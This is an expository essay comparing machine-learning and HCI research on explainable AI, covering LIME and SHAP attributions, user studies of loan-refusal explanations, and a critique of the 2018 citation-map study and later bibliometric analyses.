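# The Divide Between Machine-Learning and Human-Computer-Interaction Research on Explainable AI

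## What do the two communities mean by explaining an AI system?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the behaviour or outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Most of the need for it today comes from machine learning, in which a program derives its decision rule from examples instead of following one a programmer wrote. Such a rule can contain thousands of branches or millions of numbers, and often even the people who built the program cannot say why it gave a particular answer.

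Machine-learning researchers who work on explainable AI mostly invent methods that compute an explanation from a model. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design systems for them, mostly investigate what people need from an explanation and what they do once they have one.

A refused loan shows how far apart those two activities can be. Someone applies online for a home loan. The lender's model takes in eleven facts, among them income, credit history, the size of the loan, marital status and whether the property is in a town or the countryside, and it returns a refusal. The applicant wants to know why. So, perhaps, does the loan officer who has to stand behind the decision. (The eleven facts are real: they come from a public set of 614 past home-loan decisions, and both of the loan experiments described below use it.)

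### A score for every fact

In machine-learning papers, an explanation is typically a feature attribution, a list that scores how much each input pushed the model's output up or down. This is a post-hoc explanation, meaning software computes it after training without changing the model. The alternative is to build an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its rule directly. Lenders often use post-hoc explanations. According to *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026), financial institutions commonly adopt two attribution methods, LIME and SHAP.

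Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It needs no access to the inside of the model, only the ability to feed things in and read what comes out. For the refused application it would go like this:

1. Make thousands of altered copies of the application, each keeping some of the original entries and blanking or replacing the rest.
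2. Run every copy through the lender's model and record the output.
3. Weight each copy by how closely it resembles the real application.
4. Fit a simple weighted sum to the recorded outputs, using only a handful of the entries and giving the close copies the most influence.

The coefficients of that weighted sum are the explanation. Formally, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the lender's model, π is the closeness weight, and L is the weighted squared error between g and f. Ω penalises complexity, and in practice it caps the number of entries g can use.

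"Local" in the name means that the weighted sum imitates the model only for cases close to this applicant's. A different applicant may get quite different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model is very uneven even close to the application, there may be no faithful explanation in the form of a weighted sum. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does.

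SHAP treats the same problem as one of dividing responsibility for a prediction among the model's inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) borrows the Shapley value, a rule from 1950s game theory for splitting a payout among players who earned it together. Suppose the model gives the average applicant a 70% chance of approval and this one 30%. SHAP divides the 40-point difference among the entries in the application. It reveals the entries one at a time and records how far each moves the estimate, but the result depends on the order. If credit history comes first, the estimate might drop from 70 to 40, and the loan amount then lowers it to 30. If the loan amount comes first, the estimate might drop only to 65, and credit history then lowers it to 30. SHAP averages over the orders, so credit history gets −32.5 and the loan amount −7.5, which add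 up to exactly −40.

With eleven entries there are about 40 million orders, so in practice software approximates. The general formula for the score of entry i, out of M entries, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other entries. f(S) is the model's expected output when only the entries in S are known, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the entries in S come before i.

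Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up scores in this way, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must sum to the model's output. An absent entry must score zero. If the model changes so that an entry contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other entries are, that entry's score must not fall. They also showed that LIME's weighted sum has the same form and that different weights in step 4 would produce the Shapley values. LIME's own weights are a rule of thumb, so its scores may not sum to the model's output.

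The proof settles less than it might seem to, because most models cannot leave out an applicant's income. The software instead substitutes other incomes from the data, and a common shortcut assumes that an applicant's entries vary independently, though incomes and loan amounts plainly vary together. Some of the scores therefore depend on the model's output for highly implausible applicants.

### What the applicant asks and what the officer does

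An HCI paper on the same refusal would start with people. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, described a rejected applicant to online participants and collected 397 usable responses. One group learned only that the lender had rejected the application. A second also saw the facts the model used. A third saw those facts plus a ranking of their general importance, and a fourth saw all of this plus three counterfactuals, small changes to the application that would have led to approval. Of the people given no explanation, 79% felt they lacked the information to judge whether the procedure was fair. Of those given the fullest explanation, 22% still wanted more information.

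The participants' questions are more informative than the percentages. One asked, "What kind of value does each factor hold?", which a feature attribution answers reasonably well. Others asked how many loans the applicant had taken out before, but the model was never given that information and so cannot score it. Some wanted the thresholds for approval. One asked after reading the counterfactuals, "Why would a rural area be more easily accepted?" Several objected to gender being on the list at all. LIME or SHAP can show that gender barely affected the output, but neither can justify including it.

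The study is limited because participants judged a loan refusal given to someone else, and the questionnaire measured whether they felt informed, not whether they could have spotted an unfair lender. Schoeffer and colleagues themselves say it is a problem if more explanation raises trust whether or not the system deserves it.

Other studies give participants more control over what is explained. In *Information That Matters* (2024), participants asked their own questions about an algorithmic decision system instead of seeing explanations that researchers had chosen in advance. They had half an hour to question an examiner, who answered aloud, before voting on whether to adopt the system.

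*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which presents a software toolkit, sorts the users of a credit model into three types. One is the loan officer, who wants to know how earlier customers with similar profiles repaid. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) put 306 people in the officer's role to study how they used explanations. Each person judged ten applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Some got only the advice. The rest could also consult SHAP scores and four other kinds of explanation, through a dashboard or a chat.

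Participants agreed with the system in 85% to 89% of cases when they had explanations and 74% when they didn't, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. When participants had started with the right answer and the system then gave the wrong one, they kept their answer 57% of the time on average without explanations, 29% with the dashboard, and 11% with a chatbot built on a large language model. So all of Lundberg and Lee's theorems can hold while the officer gets worse at overruling bad advice.

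### Two lineages

Explanation in AI is much older than LIME. In *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*, Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018) trace it to the expert systems of the late 1970s and 1980s, which reasoned from if-then rules and often advised on medical decisions. These programs could explain a conclusion by displaying the rules they had applied, which were already readable. Neural networks have no such rules to display, because they store what they learn as numerical weights. From the 1990s, some researchers tried to extract readable rules from neural networks, while others worked on explaining Bayesian networks, which reason with probabilities.

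The current wave of research on explainable AI began after 2015. LIME and SHAP appeared within about a year of each other, the US defence research agency DARPA funded a programme on explainable AI, and the European Union passed a data protection law that many read as granting a "right to explanation".

HCI's interest in explanation grew out of context-aware systems and had little to do with machine learning. These systems act on what they detect about their surroundings, as when a house adjusts the heating after everyone has left. Cheap sensors and mobile devices made them possible in the late 1990s, but users could not always tell what the sensors had picked up or why something had just happened. In 2001 Bellotti and Edwards, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, argued in *Intelligibility and Accountability* that sensors cannot detect some human aspects of a situation. They concluded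 that a context-aware system must defer to its users, and that it must therefore be intelligible, meaning that it can show them what information it has, how it got it and what it is doing. Later HCI work broke intelligibility down into the questions a user might ask about why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, and what would happen if conditions changed.

This kind of explanation is meant to let someone intervene. That is more demanding than accounting for an output, and it helps explain why HCI researchers are unimpressed by an attribution that is correct but that its reader can't act on.

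The two communities also publish in different places. Machine learning's main conferences are ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, where SHAP appeared. HCI's are CHI (the field's largest), IUI (intelligent user interfaces) and CSCW (computer-supported cooperative work). Some venues publish both kinds of work, such as FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency that accepts technical, legal and social research. The refused-loan study by Schoeffer and colleagues appeared there. Even so, in 2018 Abdul and colleagues judged the two streams of research "relatively isolated", based on a map of citations.

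### Interpretable, explainable, intelligible

Vocabulary is inconsistent across the two fields. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, use "interpretability" for a system's ability to explain itself or to present things in terms a person can understand, which makes explaining a part of interpreting. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, distinguish the two. For them, an interpretable account is one a person can follow, while an explainable system must give an account that is also complete, meaning that it accurately describes how the system operates, and that stands up to questions and audits. By this definition, every explainable model is interpretable, but not the other way round.

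Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, complain that authors still use "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. They tie interpretability to "how" a model reached its decision and explainability to "why". *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) mentions many other ways to distinguish the two terms.

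HCI researchers are no more consistent in their terminology. Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021), in *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, reviewed 222 papers and found that researchers often use the terms interchangeably while assuming different things about the user. Those who write about intelligibility tend to assume a user who actively questions the system, while those who write about explainability tend to assume one whom the system informs. The refused applicant could be either, depending on whether they can question the system on a screen or only receive a letter.

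The terms are confused partly because they developed in separate literatures, and each new paper is free to redefine them. The property itself is also hard to define, since whether an account is understandable depends on who is reading it. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a machine-learning practitioner may be able to read a small Bayesian network, while a layperson would do better with a few weighted features. The confusion also makes existing work harder to find, which Eiband and colleagues list among the problems. A researcher who searches for "interpretable", for example, will miss work filed under "intelligible". XAI in its broad sense covers all of this work, whichever term a paper uses.

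### Three levels of evaluation

Because the two communities disagree about what an explanation is, they also disagree about how to test one. The machine-learning researchers Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a three-level scale for these tests, and both communities can place their work on it.

Application-grounded evaluation is at the top, and it involves real users doing their real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of a diagnostic system, which researchers should test by having doctors make diagnoses with it. In lending, working loan officers would decide actual applications while researchers counted how many of the model's errors the officers caught. An important baseline is how well a human-written explanation helps with the same task. They credit HCI with a "strong ethos" of testing in this way, and admit that it is slow and expensive.

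Human-grounded evaluation still involves people but simplifies the task. In the LIME paper, for example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained two text classifiers to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. One relied on accidents of the data, such as words in the message headers, and the other had been cleaned up to reduce this. The first scored higher on the standard test (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning looked at explanations from both classifiers and said which would do better in the real world. Most correctly chose the second, despite its lower score on the standard test.

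Functional evaluation, the lowest level, uses computed measures and involves no people. In an example from the same paper, the researchers trained models that could use at most ten features for any one prediction, so that they knew which features mattered, and then checked how many of these LIME recovered. It recovered more than 90%. This is good evidence that LIME's explanations are faithful to simple models, but it doesn't show whether anyone would understand them. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept such tests mainly where earlier experiments with people have validated the measure, where a method is still immature, or where an experiment on people would be unethical.

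Their rule is that the evaluation should match the claim, and it applies to both communities. Lundberg and Lee tested SHAP on people in two small studies, with 30 and 52 participants. One asked participants to divide responsibility for a made-up sickness score between a fever and a cough, and their answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with LIME. But the task assumes that an explanation is a division of credit, which the applicant asking about thresholds would dispute. An HCI study also doesn't reach the top level just by having participants. The 306 people who played loan officer for He and colleagues worked through ten selected cases from a public dataset, and no real mortgage depended on their decisions, so that study also counts as human-grounded on this scale.

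## What did the 2018 citation map show?

Abdul and colleagues based their "relatively isolated" conclusion on a citation map of more than 12,000 papers, placed according to the earlier work they cited. They presented the map at CHI in April 2018 as groundwork for an HCI research agenda on explanation. A conventional review could hardly have covered so many papers from about 100 publication venues. The gap on the map separates older from newer work at least as clearly as it separates HCI from machine learning.

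### Choosing the papers

The map starts from 289 "core papers" about explanation. To assemble them, Abdul and colleagues first listed 104 papers they considered formative. They then searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for papers whose keywords included variations of "intelligible", "interpretable", "transparency", "glass box", "black box", "scrutable", "counterfactuals" or "explainable". The search added 261 papers.

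They combined the two methods because keywords in this area are so inconsistent. A search misses relevant papers and picks up others that use the same word for something else. "Location transparency", for example, is a networking term that has nothing to do with understanding a system. Removing such papers cut the set from 365 to 289. They then used Google Scholar to find 12,412 papers that cite the core papers.

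The whole map depends on those 289 papers. The researchers went back to the set whenever a topic they expected, such as the psychology of explanation, was missing, so the map's topics partly reflect what they expected to find. They acknowledge that choosing papers by hand may have introduced bias. To reduce this, they suggest adding the most central citing papers to the set, tracing references backwards as well, and repeating the process.

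They don't say how many of their hand-picked papers remained in the final 289. The search supplied only 261 papers, so at least 28 of the 289 (10%) must have been hand-picked, and at most 104 (36%) were. The topics they removed look like ones the keyword search picked up by accident, so the true share is probably closer to 36%.

Starting from a fixed core of 289 papers also hides some contact between the fields, a consequence they don't discuss. If a machine-learning paper cites both LIME and an HCI experiment outside the core, the map records only the citation of LIME. Nobody can tell from the map how much contact is missing.

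### From citations to distances

The 289 core papers and the 12,412 citing papers form a citation network, a graph in which each paper is a node and each citation is a link. The researchers drew this network with Gephi, a free graph-visualization program, using its layout algorithm ForceAtlas2.

Jacomy, Venturini and colleagues (2014) describe the algorithm as a simulation of a physical system in *ForceAtlas2, a Continuous Graph Layout Algorithm for Handy Network Visualization*. All nodes repel each other like charged particles, while links pull connected nodes together like springs, with a force that increases with distance. The program moves the nodes step by step until the forces roughly balance, which produces the map. The algorithm does not use a paper's topic, authors or place of publication.

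Core papers end up close together through co-citation, when later papers cite both. Suppose the core contains both LIME and Bellotti and Edwards's 2001 paper on context-aware systems. A new paper that cites both is linked to each, which pulls them towards each other. One such paper makes little difference, but a few hundred would bring the two close together. If no later paper cites both, repulsion drives them apart.

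Papers that cite only one core paper settle around it because they have no other links. ForceAtlas2 encourages this by making the repulsion between two nodes proportional to (links of the first + 1) × (links of the second + 1). A node with few links is therefore repelled only weakly and can sit close to a heavily cited one. This makes the map tidier and makes the clumps around popular papers look tighter.

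Jacomy and colleagues, who developed the ForceAtlas2 layout algorithm, warn that its result varies with the starting positions and that a single node's position means nothing on its own. In *What do we see when we look at networks*, Venturini, Jacomy and Jensen (2019) tested the technique on 5,985 jazz musicians and bands, linked wherever one's Wikipedia page pointed to another's. An older layout algorithm drew the network as a shapeless tangle. ForceAtlas2, with adjusted settings, spread it out so that early jazz lay at one end and later styles at the other. But the distance between two musicians on the page only loosely matched the number of links separating them in the data.

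Venturini and colleagues advise readers to look for dense regions and the empty spaces between them, and to ignore the distance between individual nodes. They consider such maps useful for exploring data but unsuitable for confirming a hypothesis. Abdul and colleagues are more confident, and at one point write that their analysis and map "objectively show" that certain clusters are far from the centre.

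A cluster is a group of papers with more links among themselves than to the rest. The researchers drew the boundaries by eye, following the gaps in the picture, and merged neighbouring clusters that had similar roots. After discarding the smallest they had 28 clusters, which they grouped into nine communities:

| Community | Typical subjects |
|---|---|
| Early artificial intelligence | Expert systems, Bayesian networks, extracting rules from neural networks |
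| Intelligent systems, agents and user interfaces | Recommender systems, software agents, tools for debugging learned models |
| Ambient intelligence | Sensors, smart homes, context-aware systems |
| Interaction design and learnability | Gesture control, feedback, learning to use complex software |
| Interpretable machine learning and classifier explainers | Interpretable models, explanations of classifiers and deep networks |
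| Algorithmic fairness, accountability, transparency, policy and journalism | Discrimination, legal duties to explain, reporting on algorithms |
| Causality | Models of cause and effect, counterfactuals |
| Psychological theories of explanation | Types of explanation, their role in learning and reasoning |
| Education and cognitive tutors | How students ask questions, computer-based tutoring |

None of the nine communities is called HCI. HCI work is spread across at least three of them (intelligent interfaces, ambient intelligence and interaction design) and also appears in the fairness community. So the claim that HCI and machine learning are isolated from each other is an interpretation that depends on which communities one counts as HCI and which as machine learning.

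### What a modularity of 0.707 means

Abdul and colleagues checked the cluster boundaries they had drawn by eye by having Gephi divide the network automatically, using a procedure that looks for the division with the highest modularity. This produced 33 clusters with a modularity of 0.707. The researchers had set the procedure to favour more and smaller clusters, and the five additional ones fell inside clusters they had already labelled. They concluded that the automatic division was largely consistent with their own.

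Modularity measures how far the links in a network stay inside clusters, compared with what chance would produce. Newman and Girvan (2004) introduced it in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. In the notation used here, the formula is

Q = Σ [ L/m − (d/2m)² ]

The sum runs over the clusters. L is the number of links inside a cluster, m is the number of links in the whole network, and d is the cluster's total degree, which is the number of links each paper in it has, added up. A link between two papers in the same cluster counts twice in d. L/m is the share of all links that fall inside the cluster. The squared term is the expected share if every paper kept its number of links but the links joined papers at random.

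For example, a network of ten papers in two groups of five, with 8 links inside each group and 2 between the groups, has m = 18 links. Each group has L = 8 and d = 8 × 2 + 2 = 18, so it contributes 8/18 − (18/36)² ≈ 0.444 − 0.25 = 0.194, and the two together give Q ≈ 0.39. Putting all ten papers into a single cluster would give 1 − 1 = 0. Without the subtraction, this trivial division would score highest.

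A modularity of 0.707 is high by the standard of Newman and Girvan, who report that networks with strong community structure typically have values between 0.3 and 0.7 and that higher values are rare.

The score is easy to misread as a percentage, though. In the toy network, 89% of the links stay inside a group, but the score is only 0.39 because half the links would stay inside two equal groups by chance. With 33 clusters, as few as 3% would stay inside by chance if the clusters were equal in size. By the formula above, a score of 0.707 is then compatible with as few as 74% of the links staying inside clusters. The literature on explanation could therefore score much higher than the toy network even if a smaller share of its links stayed inside clusters.

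For comparison, Arenas, Duch and colleagues computed the modularity score for the world's airports, linked by passenger flights in 2000 and 2001, in *Size reduction of complex networks preserving modularity*. They got 0.707, over 25 communities. Airports have more connections within their own region than beyond it, but they are not isolated from each other.

High modularity scores can also arise by chance. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo showed in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* that randomly generated networks have divisions with substantial modularity. Karrer, Levina and Newman (2007) explain in *Robustness of community structure in networks* that the number of possible divisions grows so fast with a network's size that some will almost certainly score well, even if the links mean nothing. They conclude that high modularity is necessary for real communities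 but does not prove that there are any.

One common safeguard is to compare the score with the best scores of random networks of the same size. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007), a critique of the measure, gives a further reason to do this when it points out that the maximum score usually rises as networks get bigger. Karrer and colleagues prefer to move a small share of the links at random and see whether the same clusters come back. Abdul and colleagues report neither test. Their clusters make sense as subjects, which random clusters would not, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the 0.707, but without the comparison to random networks we can't tell how much it does explain.

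The shape of the network probably matters more than chance. Bagrow (2012), in *Communities and bottlenecks*, calculated the modularity of simple branching trees. In one tree, a central node has four neighbours, each of those links to three more nodes, and each of those to three more, for 53 nodes in all. Dividing this tree into its main branches gives a modularity of about 0.7, even though no branch resembles a tightly knit community, since each has only the links it needs to stay connected.

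A citation network grown from 289 core papers may be partly treelike, because a paper that cites only one of them is attached by a single link. Arenas and colleagues proved that, in the division with the highest modularity, a node with a single link always belongs to the same cluster as its neighbour, so these papers only add links inside clusters. Attaching ten such papers to each group in the toy network raises Q from 0.39 to 0.45, although the links among the original ten papers have not changed. The network now has 38 links, with 18 inside each group and the same 2 between them.

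Abdul and colleagues don't say how many of the 12,412 papers cite only one core paper, but their other data contain a hint. From the citing papers whose text they could obtain, they extracted 6,597 abstracts and 10,891 paragraphs that mention a core paper. That is about 1.7 paragraphs per paper, so many papers probably mention the core literature in only one paragraph, though a single paragraph can cite several core papers.

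The automatic check is also not independent of the picture it was meant to check. Noack (2008), in *Modularity clustering is force-directed layout*, proved that modularity is a special case of the quantity that force-directed layouts minimise. ForceAtlas2 doesn't use exactly the forces in the proof, but ForceAtlas2 and modularity clustering both put densely linked papers together and separate sparsely linked ones. Agreement between them shows that the researchers read their picture competently, but it is weak evidence that the communities would appear under a different kind of analysis.

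The most serious limitation of modularity as evidence of a divide is that it is one number for the whole network, so it doesn't distinguish the boundary between interpretable machine learning and intelligent interfaces from any other. Abdul and colleagues had hand-picked some papers on animation and projectors, thinking they might be relevant to explainable AI. These papers formed their own clusters far from the centre, which the researchers took as a sign that their method could withstand a few poorly chosen papers. But clusters on remote subjects also raise the modularity score, and would do so even if machine-learning and HCI researchers cited each other constantly.

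### What the papers were about

A citation map doesn't show why one paper cites another, so Abdul and colleagues divided the central part of the network into four subnetworks and analysed the text in each. They used the abstracts of core and citing papers, and the passages where a citing paper mentions a core one. They had usable text for only about 53% of the citing papers, because many PDFs were not freely available and they kept only those in English.

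The researchers analysed the citing papers with topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words which tend to occur in the same documents. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, which treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities over words. An abstract about a film recommender might be mostly a topic containing "recommendation", "rating" and "item", with a smaller share of one containing "trust" and "user". The researchers had to choose the number of topics and name them. They tried different numbers until the topics seemed neither too general nor too specific, then labelled each topic by looking at its 30 most probable words. They labelled the core abstracts themselves, by reading them.

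Finally, they drew a network of topics for each subnetwork, linking two topics if they occurred in the same text or if a text on one cited a text on the other. They removed the weaker links to keep the drawings readable, but acknowledge that this hid less common topics, including explanations for smart thermostats.

The largest and most central subnetwork, called intelligent and ambient systems, ranges from expert systems through recommender systems to context-aware devices. Ideas had spread freely within it. For example, the practice of letting users ask a system "why?" began in tools that helped people debug software, and researchers on both intelligent interfaces and context-aware systems adopted it. Research on these topics strongly emphasized testing systems with real users.

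Another subnetwork connected papers on algorithmic fairness with papers on interpretable machine learning. The fairness papers dealt with social problems such as discrimination and privacy, while the interpretability papers dealt with methods. According to Abdul and colleagues, researchers in both areas appeared to validate their work mainly on commonly available datasets.

Of the study's findings, this contrast comes closest to showing how the two communities' habits differ. On Doshi-Velez and Kim's scale, it is roughly the difference between functional evaluation and the two levels that involve people. But it is based on which topics were prominent in the texts, and the researchers did not count how many papers in each subnetwork ran a user study. The subnetworks also covered different subjects. Intelligent and ambient systems were often consumer products, whereas the interpretability papers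 tended to concern medicine or finance, and the fairness papers courts and public policy. It is much easier to test a film recommender on volunteers than an explanation on judges deciding bail, so a researcher from either field might have used a dataset instead of judges.

The remaining two subnetworks do not fit a simple division between human-centred HCI and technical machine learning. One covered theories of explanation, linking research on causality and cognitive psychology through a shared interest in counterfactuals. Abdul and colleagues found that research on interpretable machine learning made little use of the psychology. They found, "rather curiously", that the interaction-design papers in the last subnetwork were also far from the psychology. HCI researchers who studied how people learn to use an interface apparently drew on theories of explanation no more than machine-learning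 researchers did.

### Old and new

The finding most relevant to a divide is in the map's caption, where Abdul and colleagues write that research on recommender systems, intelligent agents and context-aware systems is closely related, while recent work on algorithmic fairness and interpretable classifiers is "mostly developing independently". They put fairness and interpretability in the same subnetwork because the two are close, so "independently" must mean separately from the older research on explanation.

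Much of that older research came from AI. The intelligent and ambient subnetwork has its roots in expert systems. Later research was influenced by work on explaining those systems, and by work on Bayesian networks and case-based reasoning (which solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one). Recent work on interpretable machine learning was poorly connected to all of this research. Even within machine learning, papers from the mid-2000s on explaining classifiers were more strongly related to the expert-systems and Bayesian-network clusters than to newer machine-learning work on much the same problem.

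The researchers offer three possible reasons. The new methods may use different techniques that make the old ones obsolete, they may address different problems, or their inventors may have overlooked earlier work. The map doesn't show which explanation is right. Neglect is at least plausible, because research on extracting rules from neural networks was isolated on the map even though its practitioners were still publishing and some had begun to work on deep networks, the focus of the new interest.

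The gap on the map does not cleanly separate AI researchers from HCI researchers, because both are on each side. Expert systems, a branch of AI, are on the HCI side, and some of the fairness studies on the other side appeared at CSCW, an HCI conference.

The papers' difference in age would by itself produce some of that space, a possibility Abdul and colleagues don't raise. Co-citations take time to accumulate, so a new literature would start out near the edge of such a map whatever its authors had read. LIME appeared in 2016 and the researchers were consulting Google Scholar in January 2018, which left less than two years for later papers to cite it alongside HCI work. Bellotti and Edwards's 2001 paper had about sixteen years to become connected to recommender systems and software agents.

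Age can't explain everything, however. A machine-learning researcher writing in 2017 could cite a paper from 2001, and if many had done so, their papers would have pulled the new clusters towards the old ones. The mid-2000s work on classifiers shows that such ties can form. A fairer test would take only citing papers from 2016 and 2017, count how often those that cite the new interpretability work also cite HCI research, and compare that with the rate expected by chance. The researchers coloured each paper on the map by its age and used the colours to describe trends, but they didn't make this comparison.

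The map also doesn't directly measure how often HCI and machine-learning papers cite each other. It uses co-citation, showing two papers as close if later authors cite them together, even if neither paper's own authors had heard of the other. Co-citation has no direction, so it can't reveal whether, for example, HCI researchers cite machine learning heavily but get few citations in return. Measuring that would require assigning every paper to a field, for instance by its venue, and counting the references in each direction.

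Abdul and colleagues discuss whether citations are a good measure. They assumed that a paragraph citing a core paper is about that paper, but they mention evidence that authors at CHI often cite shallowly. They argue that citation analysis is a well-established method and that a network this large should be less sensitive to noise. That is reasonable for random errors, which tend to cancel out in a large sample. But a large sample doesn't correct for a biased choice of core papers, because the 12,412 citing papers can be connected only through the 289 core papers the researchers started with.

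The literature has also grown beyond what the 2018 map covered. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability and interpretability. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) reports growing citation across fields in a collection of 5,199 papers.

At least one group of machine-learning authors, Gilpin and colleagues, read the map almost at once. They discussed the study in several paragraphs of their survey of interpretability, which they posted about two months after the CHI conference. They wrote that it revealed areas of psychology and social science they had not identified as related to their own subject. They named fairness and interpretable machine learning, and the theories of explanation, as the parts of the map that mattered most for their research.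 They did not include intelligent and ambient systems in that list, though they described them as the largest and most central part of the map.

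## Do later citation studies find the same separation?

Later citation studies find many divisions within research on explainable AI, but none counts how often HCI and machine-learning papers on explanation cite each other. Most sort papers by discipline, subject or shared references, and each method blurs the boundary between the two communities differently.

### Computer science as a single field

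The most hopeful evidence comes from a collection of 5,199 papers that Jacovi completed at the end of 2022. A keyword search of Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, supplied 3,101 of them. Each had to match at least two keywords, such as "interpretability" and "saliency", in its title or abstract, because matching only one let in too much irrelevant work. In a random sample of 100 of these papers, 99 were relevant. Published reading lists supplied another 766. Jacovi then checked the 2,000 works that the papers collected so far cited most and added 648 that were about explaining AI. Finally, a program followed citations forwards and backwards, keeping any paper that matched two keywords, until it found nothing new. This added 709 papers, and a last check removed 25 that had been included by mistake.

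The keywords include "explainability" and "HCXAI" (human-centered explainable AI) but not "intelligibility". Older HCI work on intelligibility could therefore enter the collection mainly through a reading list or by being heavily cited. An HCI paper that other researchers ignored is likely to be missing, though a study of the divide would need such papers. Jacovi acknowledges that the collection favours computer science, influential papers and papers that use the chosen terms.

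Disciplines are mixing more within the collection. The literature outside computer science grew fastest in 2016, 2018 and 2021. Jacovi also assigned each author to the field they mostly publish in, and counted a paper as cross-field if its authors came from at least two fields. The share of cross-field papers rose over the years, if one treats 2016 as an outlier.

None of this can show whether HCI and machine learning have come closer, because Semantic Scholar's field labels put both under computer science. A NeurIPS paper citing a CHI paper appears in the data as one computer-science paper citing another, and a paper written jointly by a machine-learning researcher and an HCI researcher doesn't count as a collaboration across fields. The growth that Jacovi reports could come largely from medicine, where the number of papers rose exponentially, and it would look much the same whether HCI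 and machine learning had merged or stayed as far apart as they were in 2018.

The labels are also unreliable for telling disciplines apart. Jacovi lists the ten psychology papers that computer-science papers on explainable AI cite most, and two of them are about computing attributions for neural networks. The equivalent list for philosophy includes two books on causality by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist.

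These lists do show that computer scientists cite narrowly from some other fields. The ten most cited philosophy works receive 32% of all the citations that computer-science papers in the collection make to philosophy. In law, a single article, "Accountable Algorithms", receives 44.4%. The percentages in the law list are consistent with a total of just 54 citations, 24 of them to that article, so a few authors could have changed the result by citing other works. In psychology, by contrast, the ten most cited papers receive less than 7% of the citations, about the same share as the top ten within computer science.

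### Citations that should be there

In *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, Cunningham and Greene (2024) grouped papers by their citations rather than by field labels. They started from Jacovi's collection and added every paper that cited, or was cited by, more than one paper in it. The resulting network has 20,604 papers published between 1889 and 2023, with 306,668 citations among them. This rule excludes papers with only one link to the original collection, and such papers may have inflated the modularity score of the 2018 map.

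For each year, a program then divided the network into densely linked groups, and it matched groups from different years if they shared enough papers. This let Cunningham and Greene follow 435 research areas as they formed, split, merged or dissolved. The areas contain between 3 and 320 papers, with a median of 50. One area on neural networks split before 2005, and the part about extracting rules from those networks was still growing years later.

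To measure how much two areas have to do with each other, they calculated a citation probability:

p = (citations between A and B) / (papers in A × papers in B)

The denominator is the number of possible pairs of papers, one from each area. If area A has 50 papers and area B has 40, there are 2,000 pairs, and 20 citations between them give a probability of 1%. Dividing by the number of pairs stops large areas from looking close just because they contain many papers. But it may overcorrect, because reference lists don't get longer as the literature grows. If every paper in A cites two papers in B, the probability is 5% when B has 40 papers but only 0.6% when B has 320.

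Areas with nothing in common are expected to have a low probability, so Cunningham and Greene also estimated what it should be for each pair. They fitted a regression model to all pairs of areas, using two predictors. The first was the similarity of the papers' text, as measured by a language model trained on scientific writing. The second was the similarity of the two areas' citation links with the rest of the literature. A "knowledge gap" is a probability far below the model's prediction. If the model predicted 3% for the two areas in the example, that would mean 60 expected citations, so 40 would be missing.

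Visual analytics was one of the four areas with the largest total shortfalls, and it is the closest of the four to HCI. It studies interactive graphics that help people explore data or inspect a model. Its biggest gaps were all with technical areas, including machine translation, fine-grained image recognition, adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), and an area whose automatically generated label includes "machine learning" and "comprehensibility". The last gap is the most suggestive, because researchers in both areas apparently want models that others can understand.

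But the other three areas, contrastive explanations, counterfactual explanations and medical image analysis, also had gaps with technical research. There was another gap between counterfactual explanations and research on chatbots. Cunningham and Greene sort the gaps into two kinds, neither of which is a divide between HCI and machine learning: those between a method and its possible applications, and those between applied areas working on similar problems.

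The five most isolated areas don't point to one either. They include feature selection, predicting clicks on advertisements, soil and water emissions, and diagnosing COVID-19 from chest images. Cunningham and Greene suspect that isolation does harm, and cite a review of COVID-19 image models that found none fit for clinical use because of methodological flaws. That harm would come from poor contact between medicine and machine learning, and the citations can't show that isolation caused the flaws.

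The choice of predictors also makes the method a weak test of the HCI divide. If HCI and machine-learning researchers read almost entirely different work, their areas would have dissimilar citation links. The model would then predict few citations between them, so a lack of citations would not count as a shortfall. The method can therefore identify areas that cite each other less than patterns in the existing literature predict, but it can miss a split that runs through that whole literature.

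### How much psychology either community reads

Psychology is a useful test because researchers on both sides of the divide could use its studies of how people explain and understand things. Abdul and colleagues found that neither the interpretability papers nor the interaction-design papers on their map made much use of this work.

Jacovi found that papers on explainable AI labelled as computer science cite those labelled as psychology more often than the reverse. Medical papers, however, cite computer science papers more often than they are cited by them. These results show the direction of citations between fields, not the amount, so they don't contradict the 2018 finding. Jacovi scaled the citations between each pair of fields to add up to 100%, so six citations one way and four the other look the same as 6,000 and 4,000. The papers' ages may also explain part of the imbalance, because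 older papers can't cite newer ones.

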